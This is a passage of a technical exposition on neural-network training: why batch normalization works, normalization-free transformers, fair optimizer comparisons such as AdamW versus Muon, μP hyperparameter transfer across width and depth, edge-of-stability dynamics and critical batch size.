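where |g|² is the sum of the squared entries, and g · x̂ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would shift all the values equally, and the second is the part that would stretch them about their mean. Normalization cancels both changes, so the loss cannot respond to them. The factor γ²/σ² could still make the bound larger, but Santurkar and colleagues observed that σ tends to be large in practice.

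If smoothness is what matters, other ways of normalizing should work too. The researchers tried dividing by other measures of the values' size, and the networks trained about as well. The distributions shifted more with these alternatives than in an unnormalized network, which is further evidence against the original explanation.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) soon challenged the smoothing explanation in *PyHessian*. They measured the curvature of the loss across all directions, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had looked mainly along the gradient. They studied ResNets, image networks with shortcuts that carry values past some of the layers. Removing batch normalization made the loss more sharply curved in ResNets with 32 or 38 layers, as the explanation predicts, but flatter in a 20-layer ResNet. They also pointed out that the theorem ignores interactions between layers. Santurkar and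 colleagues had avoided ResNets because the shortcuts seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization, so the two groups did not get opposite results on the same network. Still, smoothing is evidently not a general effect of batch normalization.

Higher learning rates may also help to produce the extra smoothness that is supposed to make them possible. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) cites earlier work that found this smoothness only in networks trained at higher learning rates. Its own experiments include batch-normalized networks that had high curvature and trained unstably at first.

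*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit to training being able to handle the direction and length of the weights separately. Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalized value by the same number leaves the output unchanged, as in the tenfold example, so only their direction matters. Other researchers credit batch normalization with steadier gradients or with adjusting the effective learning rate automatically. Several of these accounts could be true together, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

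### Transformers without normalization layers

In 2025 LeCun and four colleagues questioned whether networks need normalization layers at all. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, studied transformers, the design behind most language models, which normally use layer normalisation or a close relative. They plotted the inputs of these layers against their outputs in trained networks and often found an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on its nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the extreme ones. They therefore replaced each normalization layer with

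y = γ × tanh(αx) + β

where tanh is a fixed S-shaped function and the network learns α. This function treats each number separately and never computes a mean or variance.

Language models with 7 to 70 billion weights that used tanh instead of normalization reached a loss within 0.01 of the normalized versions and matched their average test scores. Training failed in image models that kept the scaling by α but not tanh, so tanh's squashing was essential to this design.

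These results show that transformers can train well without computing means and variances. They provide less evidence about batch normalization, because the replacement performed poorly in ResNets, which use it. The learned α also tracked the inverse of the inputs' spread, so the new layer still did part of what normalization does. In language models, the new layer also added a setting to tune, the starting value of α. The best values for the 7-billion-weight model were 0.8 in attention layers, which combine information from different words, and 0.2 elsewhere. For the 70-billion-weight model, they were 0.2 and 0.05.

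Theory came afterwards. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a related function that handles extreme values more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a large search, which found a function that outperformed both tanh and the usual normalization layers. This order fits LeCun's account of engineering history. But the method came from simply observing what a layer does, and its inventors tested it by removing one part at a time, as Rahimi had recommended.

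### Optimizers under equal tuning

Researchers in these debates agree that batch normalization helps, but they disagree about how much new optimizers help. The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Many papers report that the optimizer they introduce trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, whose peak learning rate for a small model was 0.0006. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. An optimizer twice as fast as the old baseline might therefore be no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

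To treat all the optimizers equally, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried a range of values, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until nothing improved. They did this for three model sizes and several amounts of data, and then retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion weights, they predicted the settings from a fitted formula. A full search for AdamW at that size found no settings that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 compared with the predicted ones. Tuning one setting at a time can miss a good combination, but they used the same procedure for every optimizer.

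Speed-up here means the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed. No optimizer's speed-up exceeded 1.4. The best optimizers, including Muon, treat a table of weights as a whole. An averaged gradient may push a table strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and Muon evens this out so that the step is about equally large in all of them. Its speed-up was about 1.3 for small models but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size Muon no longer improved results on ten standard tests, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%. An extrapolation from 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

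Using the same settings for every optimizer would not have been fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. A comparison can go wrong even when the baseline is tuned, as happened with Sophia, another optimizer with a reported twofold speed-up. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not shuffle the data fully, which greatly lowered the best rate for AdamW. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below half a billion weights.

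Another careful comparison from the same year, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. This could have become an experimenter's regress, with each group blaming the other's tuning. Wen, Hall and colleagues instead suggested that the results differed because of batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov's group used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and the two optimizers that ranked above Muon average out noise. Other researchers can test this explanation by varying the batch size.

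### When the gain depends on the conditions

Muon's speed-up may shrink with model size more because of weight decay than because of Muon itself. In a follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that fixes the length of each weight table and of each step. In networks with normalization layers, the length of many weight tables hardly affects the output, so they argue that weight decay matters mainly because it controls how fast the weights change direction. With lengths fixed, Muon's speed-up over AdamW at 1.2 billion weights was 20% to 30%, compared with about 10% under ordinary weight decay. Their derivation makes the simplifying assumption that gradients are pure noise. A run with 8 billion weights also beat AdamW, but the researchers chose the settings for both by hand, so unequal tuning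 may explain some of that gap.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a different change to Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the change appeared to reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.52. But those settings decayed the weights too strongly, which hurt the new version less because it applied less decay in total. After Xin tuned both versions, the factor was 1.03. The remaining gain grew as model size increased eightfold, the opposite of the trend that Wen, Hall and colleagues found for Muon itself. However, the models were tiny, with at most 15 million weights in use at a time, and Xin trained the larger ones with only one seed per setting.

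Which optimizer wins can also depend on what a comparison holds equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that when Muon and AdamW had the same training time on one processor, Muon did better on small image models and AdamW did better on small language models. Computing Muon's steps with the standard code took over half of the training time, which a comparison by amount of text would not show. Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's when the researchers could try only one randomly chosen setting. Someone who can't do much tuning might therefore do better with AdamW, even where a well-tuned Muon would win.

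### Knowing that, when and why

Practitioners can know that a method works, when it works, or why it works, and each needs different evidence. A fair comparison shows that a method works under the conditions of the test. To learn when it works, researchers have to repeat the comparison with different model sizes, amounts of data and kinds of network. To learn why, they need an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of changing the method, and the covariate shift explanation failed to do this.

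Companies often act on the first kind of knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several large Chinese models trained with Muon, including DeepSeek-V4, and reports that Kimi K2 processed 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. These runs show that Muon works at a scale far beyond the published comparisons, but not how much it gains, because measuring that would require training a second model of the same size with a well-tuned AdamW. Even a 10% saving could justify using Muon on such an expensive run.

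A mistaken explanation does little harm to someone who uses a method as its inventors tested it. Batch normalization sped up training just as much for people who believed it worked by reducing covariate shift. But a mistaken explanation can mislead someone designing the next method. Anyone who believed the covariate shift explanation would have rejected alternatives that shift the distributions more but train equally well.

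It is also hard to tell when a method works independently of how practitioners have adapted to it. Rahimi and Recht pointed out that people adjust network designs until the usual optimizers can train them, so a faster optimizer may give worse results on new data. Wen, Hall and colleagues saw no sign of that in language models, where training loss and test loss moved together for every optimizer. But any comparison on today's networks favours AdamW to some extent, because practitioners spent years choosing designs that it trains well.

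## Initial weights and learning rates in wider networks: a rule of thumb derived from theory

Practitioners once used trial and error to decide how large a network's initial weights should be and how its learning rate should change as its layers get wider. Theorists have since calculated a rule for each from the equations of training. Experiments have confirmed much of both rules, whereas the first explanation of batch normalization failed when researchers tested it.

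### How large the initial weights should be

Hardly anyone seems to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) asked why gradient descent from random weights did so badly in them. Part of the answer is that every layer rescales the numbers passing through it, and these rescalings multiply from layer to layer.

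Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. Suppose the weights are independent and average zero, with variance σ² (the average of their squares). In the square of the sum, the products of different weights average out to zero, leaving n terms that each average σ² times the average squared input. The layer therefore multiplies the signal's variance by nσ², and σ² = 1/n keeps it steady. ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, which halves the average square at each layer, so their weights need a variance of 2/n to compensate.

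In a linear network whose layers have 1,024 inputs and weights with σ = 0.05, each layer multiplies the variance by 1,024 × 0.0025 = 2.56. Over 20 layers the variance grows by a factor of 2.56²⁰, or about 150 million, so a typical output is about 12,000 times too large. With σ = 0.02, the variance instead shrinks by a factor of about 57 million. The variance stays constant when σ is 1/√1,024, or about 0.031. Someone choosing σ by feel would have little reason to suspect that 0.02 and 0.05 are both badly wrong.

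*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) traces the 1/n rule to Neal's work on Bayesian neural networks. Common software now applies a version of the rule by default, so many people follow it unknowingly.

### Why wider layers need smaller steps

Even with good initial weights, the learning rate still has to be chosen. The initial weights are random and independent of the inputs, so the terms in a unit's sum partly cancel, and n terms of size 1 add up to only about √n. In a training step, the gradient for each weight is the input it multiplies times a factor shared by all of the unit's weights, so the updates either all match the signs of their inputs or all oppose them. When the same example appears again, the terms added by the update all have the same sign, and their total grows like n.

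In one step, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If η is 0.001 and the inputs are about 1 in size, a step shifts the output of a unit with 128 inputs by about 128 × 0.001 = 0.128, a modest change to an output whose usual size is about 1. With 4,096 inputs, the same learning rate shifts the output by about 4.1, which is much larger than its usual size. To bring the shift back to 0.128, the learning rate must be divided by 4,096/128 = 32. If the contributions from different inputs had random signs, they would partly cancel, and dividing by √32, or about 5.7, would be enough.

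Hidden layers (those between the first and the last) therefore need a learning rate proportional to 1/n under Adam. Other layers need different rules. For example, a language model's first layer, the embedding, can keep the same learning rate as width grows, because it looks up a list of numbers for each word and does not sum over the width. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, combines these rules. The table shows how each quantity scales with width under Adam.

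| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n² | 1/n |

In a network of width n, the standard parametrization gives the output layer's initial weights a variance of 1/n and uses the same learning rate for all layers. How μP scales learning rates with width depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, μP leaves the hidden layers' rate unchanged because the gradients shrink as the network widens. For one version of Muon, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives a hidden-layer rate proportional to 1/√n.

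### Frozen and changing features

The output layer's variance of 1/n² comes from studying networks of infinite width, where sums over many random units become predictable. The limit depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change as width grows. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a very small network trained by plain gradient descent. The network takes one number x and has n hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight u, and the output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a second weight v.

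In the standard parametrization, each u starts at about 1 in size and each v at about 1/√n. One step adds θu to every v and θv to every u, where θ is the learning rate times a factthat all the weights share. The output then changes by θx times the sum of all the u², or about θxn, which is a thousand times too much at a width of a thousand.

Dividing the learning rate by n keeps the change in the output to a sensible size, but each u then moves by only θv/n. With n = 1,000, v is about 0.03, so a weight of size 1 moves by about 0.00003θ, and in wider networks it moves even less. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden units' values, known as features, don't change during training, and the network learns only by recombining them. Theorists call this the lazy regime, or the kernel regime after older methods in which people fixed the features in advance.

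μP starts each v at about 1/n, divides the learning rate for v by n, and multiplies the rate for u by n. The change in v adds about θx to the output, and each u moves by n × θ × v, which is about θ. Neither amount depends on the width, so the features keep changing even in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu chose this limit because trained networks do learn new features. If a wide language model's features stayed frozen, for example, its word embeddings would never improve.

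Ordinary networks in the standard parametrization also learn features, although in theory they would be in the frozen regime at infinite width with small steps. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this is because real networks have finite width and people train them with larger steps than the theory allows. The standard parametrization is still the most common choice, but its best learning rate changes with width.

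### Copying settings from a small model

If a step has the same effect at every width, people should be able to tune a narrow network and use its settings in a wide one. When Yang and colleagues widened a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units, its best learning rate shifted about tenfold without μP but stayed nearly the same with it.

They then compared two ways of using the same amount of computation to tune a translation model with 40 million weights. They could test five combinations of settings on the full model, or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They ran each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with the small model and 35.00 with the full one. The lower quartiles differed more, at 35.27 and 33.62, so much of the benefit was that searching on the small model gave more reliable results. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training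 diverged.

To find settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, researchers tried 256 combinations on a model with 13 million. The search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. The settings copied to BERT-large gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for published settings that other researchers had tuned well.

Their largest test used a 40-million-weight model to tune a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The tuned model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 when they retrained GPT-3 with its original settings. The comparison was flawed because the retrained model used a different kind of attention by mistake. Numerical faults also forced the team to train the tuned model in a 32-bit number format, while the one with the original settings used 16 bits. The result shows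 that the copied settings worked in a model 168 times larger, but not how much of the improvement they caused.

Makers of several open language models, including Falcon-H1 and Command A, have since used variants of μP. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites tests on transformers with up to 10 billion weights.

### Deeper networks

The original theory covered only width. In a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network sums more terms. As with width, the right scaling depends on whether those terms cancel or line up. With L blocks, multiplying each block's output by 1/√L keeps the size of the total steady when the outputs are random, while multiplying by 1/L keeps it from growing even when they all point in the same direction.

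Yang and others had argued that 1/√L works best in practice and that settings cannot truly transfer across depth with either 1/√L or 1/L. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that they do transfer with 1/L, provided that some of Adam's other settings also change with size. Under the full set of rules, called CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed stable from 2 layers to 128, but it shifted under the 1/√L rule, μP and the standard parametrization.

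Their explanation extends the idea of frozen features. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights. A training step changes the result through each weight separately and through the product of the two changes. Under the 1/√L rule, the product's share of the total change shrinks as 1/√L, so it is eight times smaller in a 128-layer network than in a 2-layer one. The deep network then responds almost linearly to its weights, unlike the shallow network that people tuned. Under the 1/L rule, the share is the same at every depth.

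In models with 1.5 billion weights, not counting embeddings, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss with the best combination of width and depth, and 34.4% less in a very deep, narrow model with 179 layers. The researchers estimated these savings from curves fitted to three model sizes. The exact learning rate mattered less in runs of realistic length than in short trials, though CompleteP still gave the lowest losses.

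These results also weaken an older rule of thumb that a language model should be about 100 times as wide as it is deep. Dey and colleagues argue that the experiments behind it made deep models look worse than they were by training them with unsuitable settings, a problem that also affected the optimizer comparisons. With CompleteP, a model only 12 times as wide as it was deep came within 1% of the best loss, whereas with μP the ratio had to be at least 39.

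Researchers still disagree about depth, as *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes, but they agree more on the limits of the width rules. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP settings carried over well to wider image models but not to a much deeper one, apparently because the update steps were too large for its deepest part.

### Why the best learning rate settles early

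Copying settings from a small model to a large one is useful only if the small model is wide enough that its best learning rate has almost stopped changing with width. But its loss must still be improving with width, or nobody would need the large model. It is odd that any width meets both conditions, and Yang and colleagues admitted that they could not explain why some do.

Hayou gave the first proof that under μP the best learning rate approaches a fixed number above zero as the width grows, while under the standard parametrization it falls towards zero. He proved this for networks of any depth without nonlinear functions, trained by plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. After one step on a single example, scaled so that its squared inputs average 1, the limit under μP is 1/L for L trained layers. This is because in a very wide network with learning rate η, each layer moves the output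 by η times the target, so L layers with η = 1/L reach the target together. At width n, the best rate differs from its limit by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quickly the best learning rate must settle as width grows for tuning on a small model to be worthwhile. Near its lowest point, the curve of loss against learning rate is roughly a parabola, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the error squared. Suppose the error and the remaining improvement available from more width both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the width. The loss added by the error then shrinks as 1/n. Quadrupling the width halves the remaining improvement but quarters the added loss, so tuning a small model beats tuning the large one directly if the models are large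 enough.

μP does not guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues built a small classification problem in which the best rate kept drifting as the network widened, too slowly for copying to save computation. In another problem it stayed put and then jumped at a width of 8,192, so someone who had tuned narrower networks would have had no warning.

For language models, they propose that a few directions of change in each layer produce most of the fall in loss, and that these are nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions improve with width but depend little on the learning rate. In small transformers trained with Adam, the 60 strongest directions reduced the loss by almost the same amount at all widths, and a learning rate tuned at width 128 was still nearly ideal at 2,048. With Muon, the improvement was spread over more directions and the best learning rate shifted more with width,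 which fits the explanation. But the explanation is still a well-supported conjecture, because the researchers did not measure precisely how fast each part settles.

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, proved that copying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wider one stays efficient if the number of training steps grows more slowly than the square root of the network's width. Their network has only one trained layer. In practice, people train larger models on more data, often a fixed number of tokens per weight. With a fixed batch size, doubling the width then quadruples the number of steps, which is far beyond what the proof covers, though copying may still work there.

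### How much of the credit belongs to μP

The 1/n rule assumes that updates stay aligned with a layer's inputs. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment in language models and found that the assumption holds only briefly. Under μP, an update should change a layer's output more than random weights of the same size would, by a factor that grows as √n. In the models tested, this advantage soon disappeared at every width.

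Large batches help explain why, because each update combines changes from many examples. Each example's contribution is aligned with its own input, but the other examples' contributions act on that input more like random noise. If the examples had nothing in common, the noise in a layer with 2,048 inputs and a batch of about a million tokens would be √(1,048,576/2,048), or about 23, times as large as the aligned part. Early in training, the examples produce similar changes, so the update stays aligned. It becomes less aligned later, when the examples have less in common.

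Weight decay then makes up for the failed assumption. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from new updates, and the size of each update relative to the weights depends only on ηλ. If someone widens a network 16-fold and divides η by 16, as μP requires, the relative updates end up a quarter as large as in the original network. If they also multiply λ by 16, the relative updates end up the same size at both widths. Learning rates transferred well only when λ was increased in this way, although the increase cancels μP's scaling later in training.

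Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's smaller learning rate helps mainly at the start of training, where it acts like warmup, the gradual rise in learning rate that many teams use. Adding a suitably shaped warmup to networks without μP gave similar transfer, though the warmup sometimes needed tuning and training was less stable at high learning rates. Simply lengthening the ordinary warmup did not work.

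Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, credit a different part of μP. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from a standard version in which every layer's learning rate already fell as 1/n. Almost all the benefit came from no longer reducing the embedding layer's rate as width grew. In the standard version, widening a model from 128 to 2,048 cut that rate by a factor of 16, which slowed learning and made training unstable.

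This does not contradict the calculation for hidden layers, because both versions used the 1/n rule there, but it does suggest that AdamW users can leave out much of the rest of μP. The two studies disagree more about weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that it made losses easier to predict but could not fix an unstable setup, and that a very stable setup transferred well without it. In their main experiments they adjusted λ to keep ηλ constant, which is the method that worked for Kosson's team. They also used a single seed for each configuration.

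### What people still find by searching

μP replaces the search for a new learning rate at every width with a division. It does not supply the number to divide. That base value still comes from trying settings on a small model, as Yang and colleagues did 256 times for BERT. Nor does the theory explain how large a step any given network can take before training becomes unstable, which depends on the curvature of its loss.

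The base value may need retuning for new data or a new task. Settings that prevent memorisation do not transfer reliably either, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines μP with a cube-root rule for training length, under which a run eight times as long uses half the learning rate.

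A new architecture can require new derivations. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* studies a transformer that keeps its weights and signals at fixed lengths. That model's learning rate did not transfer until the researchers derived new scaling rules. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list μP as evidence for a general theory, but also say that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

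Someone using μP also has to decide how small the trial model can be. For language models, Yang and colleagues suggest at least 256 units of width, 4 layers and 5,000 training steps. These minimums are written rules, but they come from experience with their own models rather than from the derivation. The scaling is also easy to get wrong in code. Dey's team corrected both their published table and their official program after other researchers found mistakes in the scaling of Adam's ε. To catch such errors, Yang's team recommends briefly training models of several widths with the same settings and looking for a mistake if a wider model does worse than a narrower one.

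## Learning rate, batch size and the curvature of the loss: a partial explanation

People who use μP still find the base learning rate by trial and error, although optimization textbooks explain how to calculate one from the curvature of the loss. Experiments in 2021 showed why that calculation fails for neural networks, and theorists have since explained much of what happens instead. They have also partly explained how the learning rate should change with the batch size and during training.

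### The textbook limit

In the toy network with one weight, w, and the loss w², η had to stay below 1. More generally, if the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). The weight shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ.

With λ = 50, the limit is 0.04. At η = 0.03 the factor is −0.5, so the weight halves in size at every step. At η = 0.05 the factor is −1.5, and a weight that starts at 1 is above 50 after ten steps.

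With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. If it is 20 in one direction and 1 in another, the limits on η are 0.1 and 2, so η = 0.11 makes the weights diverge along the first direction. The largest curvature therefore sets the limit for the whole network. Researchers call this largest curvature the sharpness, S. Formally, it is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. The textbook advice is to measure S, keep η below 2/S and ideally set it to 1/S, which in the one-weight case reaches the bottom in a single step.

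### Sharpness rises to meet the learning rate

The sharpness of a network's loss, unlike that of a simple bowl, changes as the weights move. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured this sharpness throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from all the data, so random sampling could not affect the results.

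In many networks, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. With η = 0.01, for example, it rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the one-weight calculation predicts. After about 215 steps the loss jumped. But training recovered, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. The researchers named this regime the edge of stability.

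In one run, the learning rate η was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300, so the larger learning rate had been keeping it from rising.

The textbook advice fails because it treats the curvature as a fixed property of the problem. One standard image network started with a sharpness (S) of 6.3, which allows any learning rate up to about 0.32. When the researchers followed the path that infinitely small steps would take, the sharpness climbed to 2,228. To stay within the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329. Resetting the rate to 1/S at every step worked clearly worse than using a fixed rate chosen from the initial sharpness, because the steps shrank as the sharpness rose.

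Lowering the learning rate whenever the loss rose would have slowed these runs badly. The sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) also reports a run in which the learning rate was high enough to keep the sharpness below its starting value.

### How training recovers

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained in *Self-Stabilization* why the swings do not grow forever. Suppose the weights are moving along the floor of a valley whose walls get steeper further on. At a distance x from the floor, where the walls have curvature S, the loss is higher by ½Sx². Moving towards the floor would reduce this extra loss, and so would moving to a part of the valley where S is smaller. Gradient descent pushes the weights in both directions. The push towards smaller S is proportional to x², so it is the same on both walls and doesn't cancel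 out as the weights swing from side to side.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the edge of stability, each step changes x and y roughly as follows:

new x = −(1 + ηy) × x

new y = y + η × (α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β how strongly the swings lower it. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα at each step. Once it passes 2/η, the swings grow. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, y is 10 and each swing is 10% larger than the last. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. A change of variables turns the equations for x and y into the ones ecologists use for predator and prey populations.

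Over many cycles, training stays close to the path it would take if the sharpness could not exceed 2/η. Damian and colleagues accurately predicted the loss and sharpness in three small networks, including a two-layer transformer. But they assumed that the curvature had reached 2/η in only one direction, and that ordinary gradient descent raises the sharpness.

The mechanism may also explain why warmup helps. When the learning rate is slightly too high for the current sharpness, the swings move the weights to a flatter region, but when it is far too high, training may diverge first. Raising the rate gradually gives the weights time to reach regions flat enough for a high rate.

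### The average path

In practice several directions usually reach the edge, and their swings affect each other in complicated, often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled the average path of the weights and ignored the individual swings. Swings to the left and right cancel in the average, but their squares do not. With one direction at the edge, the average path follows

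rate of change of w = −η × (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness and σ² is the average squared swing. The second term is a penalty on curvature. To keep the sharpness at 2/η, σ² must equal 2α/β, the value at which the upward and downward pushes balance. The researchers call this smooth path a central flow, and a more general version handles any number of directions.

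A central flow predicts where the weights go, how large the swings are and what the smoothed loss curve looks like. The loss along the average path never rises. The swings add about σ²/η to this loss, which explains how a bumpy loss curve can hide steady progress. The equation also separates the learning rate's effect on how fast the weights move from its effect on how sharp a region they can enter.

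The tests covered six kinds of small network, including a ResNet, a transformer and a newer sequence model called Mamba. Larger networks would have taken too much compute to simulate. The tasks were classifying a subset of small images and sorting short sequences. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights for the whole run, while the path of infinitely small steps drifted away once training reached the edge. The match was worse at very high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLU units. It was often worse too with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is the accuracy of these predictions.

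For small networks trained on full batches, this result has been derived, which is rare in deep learning. But language models train on small random batches, usually with Adam, and see most of their data only once. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) notes that nobody has definitively proved that sharpness behaves the same way in language models.

Theorists are extending the work to Adam, momentum and random batches. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a smooth model of Adam, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) derives central flows for optimizers that average past gradients. For random batches, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) tracks a related quantity called batch sharpness. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch usually let batch sharpness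 rise to a higher plateau, unless the network had already finished learning.

### Changing the batch size

When people enlarge the batch, they usually raise the learning rate too. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the rule is to raise it in proportion, based on how noise adds up. Suppose the noise in one batch's gradient has variance s². Four steps at rate η move the weights by about 4η times the true gradient and add noise with variance 4η²s². A batch four times as large has noise with variance s²/4. One step with it at rate 4η moves the weights equally far and adds noise with variance (4η)² × s²/4, which is again 4η²s², so this step can replace the four small ones.

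Adam needs a smaller increase in the learning rate η because it divides each step by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. If the gradients are mostly noise, a batch four times as large halves √v, so Adam's response to the true gradient doubles without any change in η. Doubling η then makes the response four times as large, matching the increase in batch size. In general, Adam's learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

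Both arguments assume that the true gradient barely changes during the small steps that one large step replaces. This assumption fails as the steps get longer, and a high enough learning rate makes training unstable however little noise there is. The rule for Adam also assumes that noise dominates, which is false for very large batches.

Measurements on language models fit the rules only roughly. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best learning rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.558. Doubling the batch size therefore raised the best rate by 47%, compared with 41% under the square-root rule and 100% under the proportional rule. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested more than 200 rules for models trained with a combination of Muon and AdamW. For batches of a million tokens or more, the two rules that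 came from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged. A rule fitted to experiments came closest to full retuning.

### When larger batches stop helping

Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. The run uses about the same amount of data, and with twice as many processors it takes about half as long. Above that size, the gradient already contains little noise, so averaging over more examples hardly improves it and the extra examples are mostly wasted. Simon and colleagues point out that the right batch size also depends on whether someone cares more about time or cost.

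Merrill and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly in two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. This was the largest batch that still matched the loss of a small one after the same amount of text. They took saved versions of the models from different points in training and continued each with several batch sizes, using the square-root rule to set the learning rate. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the critical size started small, grew rapidly and then levelled off. That would favour starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run. However, the method can't test the square-root rule, because it assumes the rule holds.

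Other researchers have fitted a formula for the critical batch size over a whole training run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens and the batch is also measured in tokens. This gives a critical batch of about 1.1 million tokens for a run of 10 billion tokens and about 3.4 million for a run of 100 billion, so ten times as much data allows a batch only about three times as large.

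*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compared AdamW with a new optimizer, FOAM, in an experiment that trained a small language model on 2.49 billion tokens and retuned the learning rate for every batch size. The formula gives about 0.6 million for that many tokens.

| Tokens per batch | Steps | Loss with AdamW | Loss with FOAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 4,750 | 3.370 | 3.309 |
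| 1 million | about 2,400 | 3.465 | 3.315 |
| 2 million | about 1,200 | 3.956 | 3.364 |

AdamW's loss worsens about where the formula predicts, but FOAM's loss hardly changes at a batch size of a million tokens. The larger batches had only one seed each, though the gap at 2 million tokens is too wide for that to matter much. On much larger models, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon kept improving as batches grew and AdamW did not. The critical batch size therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the model and data.

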